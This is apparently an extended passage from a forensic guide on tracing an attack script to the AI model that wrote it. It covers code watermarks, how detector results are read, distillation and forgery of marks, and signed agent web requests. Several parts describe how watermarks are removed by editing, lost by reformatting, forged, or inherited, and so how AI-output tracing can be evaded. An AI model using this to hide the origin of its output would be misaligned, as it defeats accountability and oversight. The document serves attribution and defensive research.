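The firm can start with Anthropic, which has published a list of marked models and a form for requesting access to its detector. Google is the natural second choice because it has long used a text watermark. After that, the firm would have to check the other large providers one at a time.

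This should become easier in 2027, because signatories to the European Commission's code have until 2 February that year to make their detectors work together. They can adopt a common method for routing a query to the right detector, share a detector with other companies, or add a signpost, which is a mark that anyone can read and that shows only whose detector to use. They can also use a comparable solution. Source code falls outside the legal duty, so a script might still carry no signpost.

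The firm will probably need someone else to make the request. If it reports the break-in, the police can ask for access, and under the code they pay nothing and can run unlimited tests. An independent researcher who qualifies for access could also run the test.

The sample to send is the whole script, exactly as the firm found it, because any change to the spacing or line breaks can alter the tokens the detector processes. At 1,200 tokens, the script is well above the code's threshold of 200, but the drafters set that threshold for ordinary text, not for computer programs. The 400 requests are poor samples. Each is far too short to test alone, and pooling them requires discarding repeated text, which a detector built for essays and articles may not do.

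Before sending the file to the provider, the firm should compute and record its hash so that it can detect any later change to the contents. The code entitles the person running the test to a digitally signed copy of the result, which must contain at least a hash of the submitted text, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. If the two hashes match, the firm can later show that the provider tested the same file that the firm's staff recovered from the server.

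The result must also indicate whether it is based on a watermark, file metadata or some other technique. It does not have to include a score, a threshold or a false-positive rate, so the investigator should ask for all three, because "watermark detected" is hard to weigh without them. Signatories have to measure their detectors' accuracy on content of different lengths and kinds, and figures for short scripts would be much more useful here than an average over all text.

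If Anthropic reports that it found its watermark in the script, Claude probably wrote or processed some of it. If Anthropic reports no watermark, the script may still have come from Claude, from another company's model or from a person, and the firm would then ask the next provider.

Testing for the mark can still be worthwhile long after the attack. When a signatory replaces its detector, the new one has to detect text that the company marked earlier. If the company closes without a replacement, it has to hand the old detector to the authorities.

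The firm or the police should separately ask the provider to preserve its session records, without waiting for the result of the watermark test. The test may not prompt the provider to look for the session, since the code lets it use the sample only for detection and a few related purposes, such as preventing abuse, and requires it to delete the text immediately afterwards. The provider's ordinary session records may also be close to their own deletion date.

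## Watermarks designed for source code

General text watermarks are usually weaker in code than in prose, so researchers have designed watermarks specifically for code. Some carry a message from which the firm could learn which model, or even which customer, produced the script.

### What can vary in a program

Code leaves a model few free choices because the program has to run. Take a function that averages a list of numbers:

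```python
def average(scores):
    total = 0
    for score in scores:
        total = total + score
    return total / len(scores)
```

Python's grammar requires the colons, the indentation and words such as `def` and `in`. The function's name can't change if another file calls it. The parts that can still vary are three names (`scores`, `total` and `score`) and the form of the fourth line, which could also be `total += score`. A programmer could also add a comment or a blank line, or replace the loop with `sum(scores)`.

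Comments and spacing offer the most freedom, but they often change later. Many programmers run formatting tools that rewrite spacing, quotation marks and line breaks in a standard style. This doesn't change what the program does, but it changes the tokens, which can disrupt a token-based watermark. In *MATRIX*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Black, a common Python formatter, on watermarked programs. Their watermark, which relies on names and on equivalent ways of writing a statement, survived in 97–100% of them. SWEET, an earlier watermark that biases token choice, failed because reformatting misaligned the tokens.

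SWEET marks only high-entropy tokens, where the model has several plausible options. This can still harm the code, because Kim, Park and Han found in *Marking Code Without Breaking It* that keywords and other tokens critical to syntax often have the highest entropy. At the start of a line, for example, a model may give similar probabilities to `if`, `for` and `return`, and each leads to a different program. When Nie and colleagues applied SWEET to the model StarCoder, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 50.4% to 42.8% on one benchmark.

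### MCGMark, a watermark for tracing malicious code

In *MCGMark*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to trace malicious code to the customer who had asked a model for it. To test their watermark on realistic requests, they gathered 129 examples of malicious code written by language models and 395 functions from popular malware repositories on GitHub. After discarding duplicates and harmless functions, they wrote 406 prompts, each with a function name and a description of what the function should do. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen prompt collections, notes that these prompts cover categories such as spyware and ransomware, and that the MCGMark paper reports refusals only as a side observation.

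MCGMark turns a customer's ID into bits and encodes one bit in each marked token. As with green lists, a hash splits the vocabulary into two halves at each position. The token should come from the first half if the next bit is 1 and from the second half if it is 0. The green-list method only favours one list, but MCGMark raises the scores of the chosen half until the top-scoring token is certain to be in it.

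This would break a program wherever only one token makes sense, so the software looks for outliers, tokens with far higher probabilities than the rest. If there is a single outlier, the model may use it even when it is in the wrong half. The detector will misread that bit, so the software records the exception in a second string of correction bits, which it writes into the code afterwards. Suppose the message bit is 1 but the only sensible token is in the second half. The detector reads a 0, finds a 1 in the matching correction bit and flips the 0 to a 1.

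The mark is 24 bits long, and 12 of those bits are for error correction. The other 12 can encode only 4,096 different customer IDs, but large providers have millions of customers.

MCGMark also avoids tokens that people often edit, such as names, comments, numbers, printed messages, assignments and comparisons. The model writes one token at a time, so MCGMark has to decide whether to mark a token before the line is complete. It stops marking after words such as `def` and `for` until the next line begins, and it skips anything inside brackets or quotation marks. If an equals sign appears partway through a line, it disregards any bits it has already placed in that line and writes them again later. In the averaging function, these rules leave little more than the last line to mark.

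Ning and colleagues tested three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder2 and CodeLlama, each with about 7 billion parameters. With programs limited to 400 tokens and up to three attempts at each task, the software embedded a complete mark 85.2% of the time on average. On DeepSeek-Coder, it embedded one in 361 of the 406 tasks, and the detector recovered the mark in 353 of those, or 87% of all tasks. Most of the failures involved programs that were too short or had too many lines that the rules exclude. When the researchers raised the limit to 2,048 tokens for 25 of the failed tasks, 21 succeeded.

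They did not measure a false-positive rate because they considered human-written code outside the scope of their work. That is a serious gap, since the detector converts tokens into bits whether or not the code is marked. If a program has room for several copies of the mark, the copies must agree, but if there is room for only one, the detector returns whatever ID the bits form. It could therefore return a customer's ID for a program that a person wrote.

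The evidence on code quality is also thin. The researchers used CodeBLEU, which scores how closely two programs resemble each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Marked programs scored 0.27 against their unmarked versions, while three other watermarks scored between 0.16 and 0.21. But CodeBLEU doesn't run the code, so it cannot show whether a marked program still works. Ten developers who saw 50 pairs of programs picked out the marked one 47.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. That suggests the mark is hard to notice, but it doesn't show that the mark leaves the code undamaged. The watermark also made generation seven to ten times slower.

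Ning and colleagues tested whether the mark survived editing by making 1,200 edits, such as renaming variables, changing comments and adding redundant lines, to 50 marked programs. The mark survived 1,147 of them, or 96%. However, they tested each kind of edit separately, while code in regular use accumulates many changes.

Renaming a variable can disrupt many watermarks that embed a message in a program's tokens. The detector uses the preceding tokens to work out which part of the message each token carries, so a changed name can make it misread the code that follows. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) addresses this with a small neural network trained to treat equivalent stretches of code alike. On three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SynMark recovered 80–89% of the bits in an 8-bit message from unedited code. After every variable and function was renamed, it still recovered 82–84%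 on the two models for which the paper gives that figure.

Those percentages are for individual bits, and one wrong bit can turn an account number into somebody else's. If errors were independent, a detector that got 88.5% of bits right would recover all eight only about 38% of the time. The watermark also reduced the share of problems that DeepSeek-Coder solved on its first attempt from 34.8% to 27.0%, although other message-carrying watermarks did much worse.

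### Four other places to put a mark

The four newer designs below put the mark in different places, but all assume that whoever edits the code has the marked program and not the secret key or the detector.

In CODE ACROSTIC, Lin and colleagues address the problem that much of a watermark may be in comments or in the explanation that follows the code in a model's reply. Their software first counts which tokens follow each token in a large body of existing code. It puts a token on a secret cue list if the token after it is hard to predict. The software favours green tokens only after a cue, and the detector scores only the positions that follow cues. Lin and colleagues consider the threat of someone deleting the comments, but the design also suits an investigator who has a script without the rest of the reply.

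*SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself to write recognisable code. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A second neural network, the detector, scores how recognisable each answer is, and unit tests (small checks that a program gives the right results) score whether it works. The researchers retrain the detector from time to time as the model changes. They assume that the provider hosts the model and that a customer may restructure the code but needs it to keep working.

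SWaRL has no green list, so there is no formula for how often chance alone would produce a high score. Its mark resembles a fingerprint that the provider deliberately trained into the model. Because training changes the model's parameters, a developer could in principle publish a model with the mark built in, which isn't possible when the watermark is applied by the software that draws tokens. Javidnia and colleagues did not test whether such a mark would last once other people ran and adapted the model.

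*PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) works without access to the model's internals. It adds instructions to the prompt that tell the model to begin names and comments with letters from a secret list. The software then runs unit tests and counts the initials. If the program fails a test or the pattern is too weak, the software tells the model what to fix and asks again, usually making about two requests in total.

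The detector compares the share of names that begin with listed letters to the share in ordinary code, which is between 52% and 62%. If the usual share is 55%, at least 18 of a script's 20 names would begin with listed letters by chance in about one in 1,100 scripts. Whoever writes the instructions must add the mark. A company that sells a coding assistant could do this, but an operator who connects their own harness to a model normally writes the instructions themselves.

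The fourth design spreads a message over several features of a finished program. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) encode two bits per variable by choosing among four naming styles, such as `total_score` and `totalScore`. They also use eight pairs of equivalent forms, such as `x = x + 1` and `x += 1`, to encode one bit wherever either form would do. The message is a 24-bit model identifier, enough for four characters such as "gpt4".

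The software adds between 8 and 32 check bits to the identifier, then uses a secret key to assign each feature to a bit of the combined string. Several features usually encode the same bit, and the detector determines its value by majority vote. In a typical medium-sized file, the features supply 64 votes for a 32-bit string, or two per bit. If later edits change three votes, the votes for three bits will probably be tied. The detector treats those bits as missing and uses the check bits to restore them.

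Choi and colleagues consider four levels of change to code, from new formatting to a complete rewrite, and offer guarantees for all but the last. No design in this section has been shown to survive a complete rewrite reliably. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark trained specifically for that case, but reports only partial success.

### What the tests found

Three of the four designs were tested on short programming exercises. HumanEval has 164 Python problems with unit tests, and MBPP consists mainly of small utility functions. Some of the results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a randomly chosen marked program gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

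| Design | Models and test set | Detection before changes | Effect on the code | After changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE ACROSTIC (Lin and colleagues) | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B; HumanEval | 85% of full replies; false-positive rate not given | Problems solved: 53.1% unmarked, 51.2% marked | 35% when only the code remains |
| SWaRL (Javidnia and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B; HumanEval and MBPP | AUROC 0.73 and 0.91; no true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate | Problems solved on HumanEval: 55.2% unmarked, 58.2% marked | AUROC 0.68–0.70 and 0.82–0.88 after restructuring |
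| PromptMark (Fahad and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4; HumanEval and MBPP | 64–97%, with 1% false positives | Problems solved: 64–96% unmarked, 89–97% marked | HumanEval AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.95 without comments and 0.71 after paraphrasing |
| Multi-channel (Choi and colleagues) | 1,750 Python files by people, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 | 100%, with no false positives in 1,750 files | Every marked file parses | 98% after eight variables are renamed in medium-sized files |

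The result for CODE ACROSTIC on code alone is the most relevant to the firm. Detectors for two earlier watermarks caught about 87% of full replies, but only 16% and 21% once the natural language was removed. CODE ACROSTIC did better but still missed almost two-thirds of the programs. Without a false-positive rate, nobody can say how reliable a positive result from it is.

A watermark can also have a good AUROC but perform poorly at a useful threshold. Choi and colleagues reran Kim and colleagues' watermark on short functions after correcting what they considered errors in its published software. Its AUROC was 0.87, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found only 42.8% of the marked programs. SWaRL's AUROC on HumanEval is lower, so it doesn't show that SWaRL would find many marked programs at a threshold strict enough for an investigation.

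SWaRL and PromptMark appear to improve the code, but the gains may come from extra training and retries rather than from the watermark. SWaRL's training rewards programs that pass unit tests, and the unmarked model did not have that training. PromptMark lets the model try again after a failed test, while its unmarked results have no such feedback. The extra training and retries could also hide some harm from the watermark.

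PromptMark's formal detection rule counts a program as marked only if the program also passes its unit tests, but an investigator has no unit tests for a stranger's script and would have to rely on the initials alone. The 1% false-positive rate is also imprecise, because 1% of HumanEval's 164 problems is fewer than two programs.

The multi-channel design has the strongest evidence, partly because the researchers tested human-written code and checked the detector with wrong keys. They found no false positives in 1,750 files, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.17%. The much lower rate they give, one in 16.8 million, is theoretical. They also checked only that marked files still parsed, which is a weaker test than running them. Some of the code forms treated as equivalent are so only for certain data. For example, swapping two numbers in a sum doesn't change the result, but swapping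 two pieces of text being joined does.

The identifier is much easier to recover from longer files. When the researchers randomly changed a tenth of the marked features, the detector recovered it from 94.1% of files in the longest group, which averaged 463 lines, but from only 9.8% in the shortest group, which averaged 42 lines.

### Short exploits, compiled programs and web requests

Many exploits are short, like benchmark functions, so results on those functions suggest that a short script has little room for a watermark. Nie and colleagues could fit a 4-bit message into only 70 of the HumanEval programs that GPT-4 wrote. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the averaging function would hold seven or eight bits, but their shortest string needs 32.

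In other respects, the exercises are easier to mark. They are self-contained puzzles, while an exploit has to use its target's addresses, field names and message formats, which the model can't choose freely. MCGMark's 406 tasks are much closer to real attacks, but that study is the only one that reports no false-positive rate and no check that the marked programs worked.

The firm's script is better suited to watermarking than most exploits. At 1,200 tokens, it probably has about 100 lines, similar to the GPT-4.1 files in the multi-channel tests, which averaged 109. The detector recovered the identifier from all of those files when they were unedited. After eight renames, it recovered the identifier from 59% of them with 8 check bits. The figure was 98% for human-written files of similar length with 32 check bits. However, Choi and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no deployed watermark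 could reliably attribute code to the model that produced it.

If the firm had found a compiled program, a mark in the source code would probably be of little use. Compilation removes comments and spacing, and often variable names. It may also turn equivalent statements into identical machine instructions. Javidnia and colleagues list compiled code and whole software projects as future work.

These methods suit the firm's 400 web requests even less well. A request for a page contains no local variables, loops or assignments for them to vary. If the requests were first written as text inside a program, MCGMark's rules would skip them because they would be in quotation marks. Other researchers have tried putting an identity into an agent's sequence of actions, an approach that *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) reviews. If the agent had such a pattern, 400 requests would give a detector more evidence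 than any single request does.

### Should the mark name the customer?

A mark with an account identifier would solve the firm's hardest technical problem, because the provider could decode the mark in the script and identify the account without searching through thousands of sessions. *CLMTracing* (2025) argues that identifying individual users would help developers revoke access or take legal action. It proposes giving each customer an individually marked copy of a model, which could extend tracing to models that run outside the provider's control.

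An identifier in the code also stays with it when the program is copied. Xu and colleagues point out that logs and platform records may be missing by the time someone finds the copy, because they don't travel with the code. If the provider had deleted the session, as the EU's code of practice allows, the mark might be the only remaining link to the account.

The main objection to such a mark is that it would label every customer, and the overwhelming majority would have done nothing wrong. MCGMark marks all code regardless of its purpose, because harmless code can later become part of an attack and the software does not assess intent. Every customer's programs would carry a hidden account number, and whoever held the key could connect an anonymous project to a named customer or show that two pseudonymous programmers were the same person.

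A mark can also lead to an innocent customer even when the detector works correctly. Suppose a programmer publishes a function written with a model, and an attacker later copies it into a script. The detector would correctly identify the programmer's account. Someone might also deliberately plant another customer's mark.

Technical errors add to the risk, and they become more likely as a provider issues more identifiers. Choi and colleagues' figure of one in 16.8 million is the chance that a random 24-bit value matches one expected identifier. If a provider had given identifiers to a million customers, a random value would match one of them about 6% of the time. With MCGMark's 12-bit IDs, 4,096 customers would use up every value, so any reading would match a customer. Nie and colleagues, whose marks can identify both an organisation and a person within it, simulated three organisations with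 separate keys. The detector matched between 91.8% and 100% of programs to the right organisation, depending on the organisation and the benchmark. That might be good enough for tracking software inside a company, but it is a poor basis for accusing a customer of a crime.

*Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a third party confirm that a mark is present without learning the identifier it contains. This would reduce the exposure of honest customers, but it would not prevent a wrong match or help with copied code. The mark also carries only four bits, enough for 16 identifiers.

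For most purposes, a message that identifies the model and perhaps its version is better than one that identifies the account. Investigators can use it to find the right provider and narrow the search of that provider's records, without a person being attached to every program. If the message were wrong, they would search the wrong logs, but could discover the error when they found no matching session. A provider that used account identifiers would need long ones with ample error correction and a measured false-positive rate on human-written code. Investigators would still need to compare the result with the session log before treating the account holder as a suspect.

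## What a found or missing watermark proves

Suppose a researcher with access to a provider's detector tests the firm's script and reports that it carries the provider's watermark. The firm's lawyers will ask how likely it is that the provider's model wrote the script. That depends on the detector's error rates, how likely the model was to be involved before the test, and how else the pattern could have got into the file.

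### How much a positive result adds

If an investigator has 10,000 files from many break-ins, and 100 of them came from the marked model, a detector with a 90% true-positive rate would find 90 of those 100. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 99 of the 9,900 unmarked files, so more than half of its hits would be wrong. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, it would flag an average of only about 0.1 unmarked files, and almost every hit would be right. Raising the true-positive rate to 100% would help much less, because a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would still return 99 false hits.

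These counts depend on both the mix of files and the detector. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a test result separately from that mix. It is the probability of the result if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. For a detector's flag, that is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which gives 90 for the first detector above and 90,000 for the stricter one. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. In the investigator's collection, the odds for any one file start at 1 to 99, and a flag from the first detector raises them to 90 to 99.

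The firm's script is more likely to be marked even before testing, because the firm already suspects an AI agent for other reasons. If investigators think there is a one in five chance that one of the provider's marked models wrote it, the odds are 1 to 4. A flag from the first detector raises them to 90 to 4, a probability of about 96%. The actual score can be stronger evidence than the flag. In the green-list example, 130 of the script's 200 free tokens were green. If the provider's marked scripts average 65% green, a count of 130 is about 9,300 times as probable in a marked script as in an unmarked one.

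Treating the likelihood ratio as the final odds is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) works through a case in which the evidence would fit 5 million people in a population of 505 million. The likelihood ratio is 101, but if nothing else singles out the suspect, the odds of guilt are only about 1 to 5 million. The paper recommends that the expert report the ratio and leave the prior odds to whoever decides the case. This division suits watermarks because the provider knows its detector and the police know the rest of the evidence.

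Some detectors report a probability. In *TextSeal*, a paper on Meta's own watermark, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that one of SynthID-Text's detectors learns to estimate the probability that a text is marked, and that its estimate depends on the examples it learned from. Suppose half of those examples were marked and the detector reports 98% for a file, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. If the file had only a 1% chance of being marked before the test, the probability should be about 33%. An investigator who receives a percentage should therefore ask what share of marked texts it is based on.

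Showing that a false-positive rate is very low also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a provider would need to test about 300,000 unmarked scripts without a false alarm. Sander and colleagues tested a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found that the false-positive rates of the standard tests closely followed theory down to about one in 10,000. That is reassuring for prose, but Wikipedia contains little that resembles an exploit, and repetition in code can make the calculated rate inaccurate.

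Small errors in the assumed rate matter more in large searches. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) studies how to estimate what share of a collection came from a watermarked model. In its simulations, a one-percentage-point error in the assumed rate did no harm with 2,000 documents but made the results unreliable with 100,000.

### What a negative result rules out

Suppose instead that the detector finds no watermark. Before the test, investigators thought there was a 50% chance that the marked model had written the script. Somebody has edited the script, and the detector finds the watermark in 60% of watermarked scripts edited that much. False positives are rare enough to ignore.

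Out of 200 scripts in the same position, the marked model wrote 100, and the detector misses 40 of them. It also returns a negative result for the other 100, so the marked model wrote 40 of the 140 scripts with negative results, or about 29%. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that the marked model wrote the script from 50% to 29%, which is useful but far from ruling the model out. If the starting probability were 90%, a negative result would lower it to 78%.

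The 60% figure assumes that the model was watermarking its output when it wrote the script. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model's watermark, found that Anthropic's list showed no text watermark for Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5 on the company's own services on 23 September, but did by 8 November. If one of those models wrote the firm's script in October, the script may predate the watermark. If there was an even chance that watermarking was on, the detector would find only 30% of such scripts, and a negative result would lower the probability from 50% to 41%.

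A negative result is also no evidence that a person wrote the script because, as Ye observes, a watermark test cannot distinguish other models' text from human writing.

The following example assumes that investigators begin with four possible sources, and that Anthropic and Google then each run a detector that would find 60% of their own models' scripts:

| Who wrote the script | Before the tests | After two negative results |
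|---|---|---|
| Claude | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini | 30% | 21% |
| A model without a watermark | 20% | 34% |
| A person | 10% | 17% |

After two negative results, the probability that an AI model wrote the script has fallen only from 90% to 83%. The most likely source is now a model that neither company runs.

All of these figures depend on how much editing the investigators assume. Ye shows that unless they assume some limit, they cannot rule out that the whole collection came from the marked model, because a heavily edited text can look exactly like a human one. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the text. A detection rate measured on ordinary edits is therefore a poor guide if the attacker was trying to hide the script's origin.

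### When a model wrote only part of the script

Attackers copy, adapt and combine code, so the question of whether the model wrote a script may not have a yes or no answer. Schnell (2026) makes the same point about essays in *Who Wrote This?*, since a person might draft an argument, have a model rewrite it and then revise the result. Before testing a script, investigators should decide whether to ask if the model wrote any of it, most of it, or the part that did the damage.

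If a person changes a few lines of a model's script, the watermark usually becomes weaker but may still be detectable. In *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025), every detection method tested did worse when simulated edits changed 25% of the tokens than when they changed 10%.

A positive result for an edited script doesn't show who wrote the harmful part. A model might have written an ordinary program for downloading web pages, and a person might then have added six lines that steal passwords. The watermark would be in the downloader. The six added lines would be too short to test alone, so investigators would need the session log to find out whether the model had written them too.

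Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Translations also carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word. By the same reasoning, if someone wrote an exploit in Perl and asked Claude to convert it to Python, the Python version could test positive even though a person devised the attack.

Light corrections leave a much weaker watermark, since most of the words are still the person's. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* also distinguishes a model that rewrites a document from one that only runs a formatting tool on it. The second model may not have generated any new text to mark. The article presents this as an inference, but it follows from how these watermarks work.

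Investigators can create the same problem themselves. If the firm's staff ask Claude to add comments to the recovered script and then submit that copy for testing, the detector may find a watermark that was not there during the attack. Investigators should keep the original file away from AI tools.

A model's contribution may also be surrounded by code that a person wrote long before. Sander and colleagues tested the effect of such dilution by placing 400 watermarked tokens inside unmarked Wikipedia text. A test of the whole document no longer gave a significant result, at a threshold of one in 100, once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. A method that searched for marked regions still found strong evidence in documents of 12,000 tokens. It also worked when the researchers split the marked text into three pieces, but did worse with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. The researchers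 had chosen settings that made the watermark stronger, so detection would probably be harder in code.

Suppose half of the 200 free tokens in the firm's script come from an old public library, and the model wrote the other half. The model's half has 65 green tokens out of 100 and the library's half has 50. The total is 115 out of 200, which an unmarked script would reach by chance about once in 50 times. If the firm recognises the library code and removes it before the test, the result is 65 out of 100, which an unmarked script would reach by chance about once in 570 times.

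Searching for the marked half helps less in such a short file. The search that Sander and colleagues describe would try about 96 overlapping sections of a 1,200-token script, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. A simple correction multiplies the one in 570 by 96, which gives about 17%. It is much better to identify the old code from an independent source, such as a public repository, before anyone sees the watermark scores.

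A report should also state which possibilities it compared, because the choice can affect the conclusion. The count of 115 is slightly more probable if the model wrote none of the script than if it wrote all of it. But 115 is about ten times as probable if the model wrote half the script as it is if the model wrote none.

To report what percentage of a script the model wrote, an examiner would have to estimate how much of it is watermarked. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) offers methods for estimating this share, but Ye notes that earlier work found it impossible to determine from green-list scores alone. For example, a script that is 57.5% green might contain a strong watermark in half of its tokens or a weaker one in all of them.

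### When several attackers use the same script

If three companies find the same watermarked script on their servers, a model may have written it once for one person, who then sold or published it. The other attackers might never have used an AI model. Testing all three copies gives no more evidence than testing one, because identical files produce identical scores.

The script's contents can help show whether the model wrote it for this attack. A script that works on any website could have circulated for months. One that contains the names of the firm's folders and form fields is more likely to be new, although a person could have added those names to an older script. Investigators can check whether the names appear in the parts with the strongest watermark, but an exploit seldom has enough free tokens for this check to be precise. Comparing the copies is often more informative. If the copies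 from all three companies differ only in a few addresses, someone probably reused a template.

Reuse also makes it harder to link the model's use to the time of the attack. The provider may have a record of the session that produced the code, but that session could be weeks older than the first request in the firm's server log, in which case a search limited to the minutes of the break-in would miss it.

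### When a different model produces the pattern

Developers often train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation. If that output is watermarked, the second model may learn some of the pattern, even though nobody applies the watermark to its text. An open-weight model trained this way could then produce scripts that test positive for a company's watermark, even if the attacker never used that company's service.

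Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, borrowed the word "radioactive" for training text that leaves such traces. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 14 million tokens of questions and answers, and varied the share that carried a green-list watermark. They could detect the effect even when only 5% was marked, and a result that strong would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. But they did this by giving the trained model marked text and scoring a large number of its predictions, up to millions of tokens. The signal was barely detectable in the model's ordinary output. A 1,200-token script from a model that had picked up a little marked text from the internet would therefore be unlikely to test positive.

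Heavier training on marked text can have a much larger effect. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained models on entirely watermarked text and then tested passages of only 200 tokens from them. For a green-list watermark that hashed one earlier token, the probability of a typical passage's score arising by chance was less than one in a million. With two earlier tokens, the probability rose to about one in ten. For Aaronson's method with four earlier tokens, it was three in ten, close to the one in two expected for unmarked text.

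SynthID-Text also uses four earlier tokens, which suggests that its pattern is harder to pass on, but Gu and colleagues did not test it. The *TextSeal* experiments tested SynthID with three earlier tokens. The watermark passed to a smaller model trained on about 2,400 watermarked solutions to math problems, but the researchers again needed over a million scored tokens for their test, and they needed access to the new model.

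Some watermarks last better than these. In *MarkTune* (2025), a detector found a watermark built into a model's parameters in 98.2% of that model's texts and in 91.6% of texts from a model of the same size trained to imitate it. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a specially designed mark can pass to a model that sees only the scores another model gives its answers. Neither result applies directly to Claude or Gemini, but they make it unsafe to assume that only the company holding the key could have produced a marked script.

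Someone can also forge a watermark, so a positive result may point to the wrong source. Gu and colleagues conclude that people should use watermarks to detect machine-written text but not to attribute it to a particular model. That advice is sound for anyone about to make a public accusation based on the watermark alone, but it is too strict for an investigator deciding which provider to contact first, since the provider's records can confirm or contradict the result.

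### How to word the findings

A detector should be able to return "inconclusive" when a score fits neither a marked nor an unmarked script well. *Watermarking* (2026), a proposal for auditing providers under the EU rules, sets one limit for attributing a text to a model that didn't write it and another for excluding a model that did. An investigator could do the same by requiring very strong evidence for a positive finding and a high detection rate on similar scripts for a negative one. The investigator should set both limits before the test and report any result that meets neither as inconclusive.

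If the provider reports 130 green tokens out of 200, the firm could write:

> The provider's detector found its watermark in the script. According to the provider's measurements on human-written code, an unmarked script of this length would score this high about once in 75,000 tests. The score is about 9,300 times as likely for a script generated by a marked model as for an unmarked script. This is strong evidence that one of the provider's marked models wrote the script or rewrote existing code to produce it. The result does not identify the account or the attacker, or show that the model wrote the script for this attack.

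The firm should not shorten this to "there is only a one in 75,000 chance that the model didn't write the script". That sentence reverses the probability and leaves out imitation, inherited marks and everything the investigators knew beforehand. If the provider has never measured false positives on code, the firm should describe the first figure as theoretical.

A negative finding needs the detection rate and the dates:

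> The provider's detector did not find its watermark in the script. In the provider's tests, the detector found the watermark in about 60% of marked scripts of similar length and with a similar amount of editing. The result makes it less likely that one of the provider's marked models wrote the script, but does not rule it out. The result does not apply to models that had no watermark when the script was generated, or to other companies' models, and it is not evidence that a person wrote the script.

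If the provider cannot give a detection rate for comparable code, the firm has no basis for saying how much less likely the model's involvement has become. It should then use the inconclusive wording, even if the detector's own label is "not detected". The same applies to samples that are too short, such as a single web request, and to intermediate scores such as 115 green tokens out of 200:

> The test did not establish whether the provider's models were involved. An unmarked script would score this high about once in 50 tests, and a script written entirely by a marked model would usually score higher. The result could be due to chance, later editing or a mixture of marked and unmarked code. The firm has asked the provider to preserve its records for the relevant period.

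## Signed labels on files and requests

Each of the firm's 400 requests is too short for a watermark test. A signed label works on a request of any length, because software attaches it to the request without changing the wording.

Software creates a digital signature by computing a value from the message and the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the value fits the message, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. If the signature method is sound, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

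### How an agent signs a web request

The general standard for signing web requests is *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024). Web Bot Auth applies it to automated visitors. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, proposed the protocol in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, adopted it as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026).

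Suppose an agent service at agent.example requests a page from the firm's website, shop.example:

```
GET /products?id=17 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
   "signature-agent";key="sig");created=1792000000;
   expires=1792000060;nonce="k3v9...";keyid="Qm7x...";
   tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:b81T...:
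```

The lines after the first are headers, which carry information about the request. `Signature-Agent` gives the address where the site can find the public key. `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts, which here are the site's domain (`@authority`), the method (`GET`), the path (`/products`) and the `Signature-Agent` address. It also gives the signing time, 17:46:40 UTC on 14 October 2026, and an expiry time one minute later. The last header holds the signature.

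To create the signature, the agent's software writes out the signed parts in order, one per line, adds the times and other settings as a final line, and signs the resulting text. The receiving site then takes four steps:

1. It downloads the public keys from a fixed path at agent.example, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, or uses a recent copy.
2. It picks the key that matches `keyid`, which is a hash of the public key.
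3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

The site has to look up the address and the key together, because if it searched its saved keys by `keyid` alone, it could credit the request to a domain that never published that key. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major advise sites to treat a failed check differently from one they couldn't complete. A bad signature is invalid, but if agent.example is offline and the site has no copy of the key, the request is only unverified.

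In this example, the signature covers `/products` but not `?id=17`. It would also leave out the body of a request, where a browser puts the contents of a submitted form. An agent can sign the full address, and it can protect the body by sending and signing a hash of it, but the draft requires neither. Attack payloads often travel in the query string or the body, and a signature that doesn't cover the payload doesn't prove that the signer sent it.

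### Time limits and one-time values

Someone who obtains a signed request could send it again (a replay) until the signature expires. The signed parts of the request limit what the copy can be used for. If an agent signs only the domain and its own address, the signature is valid for any page on the site.

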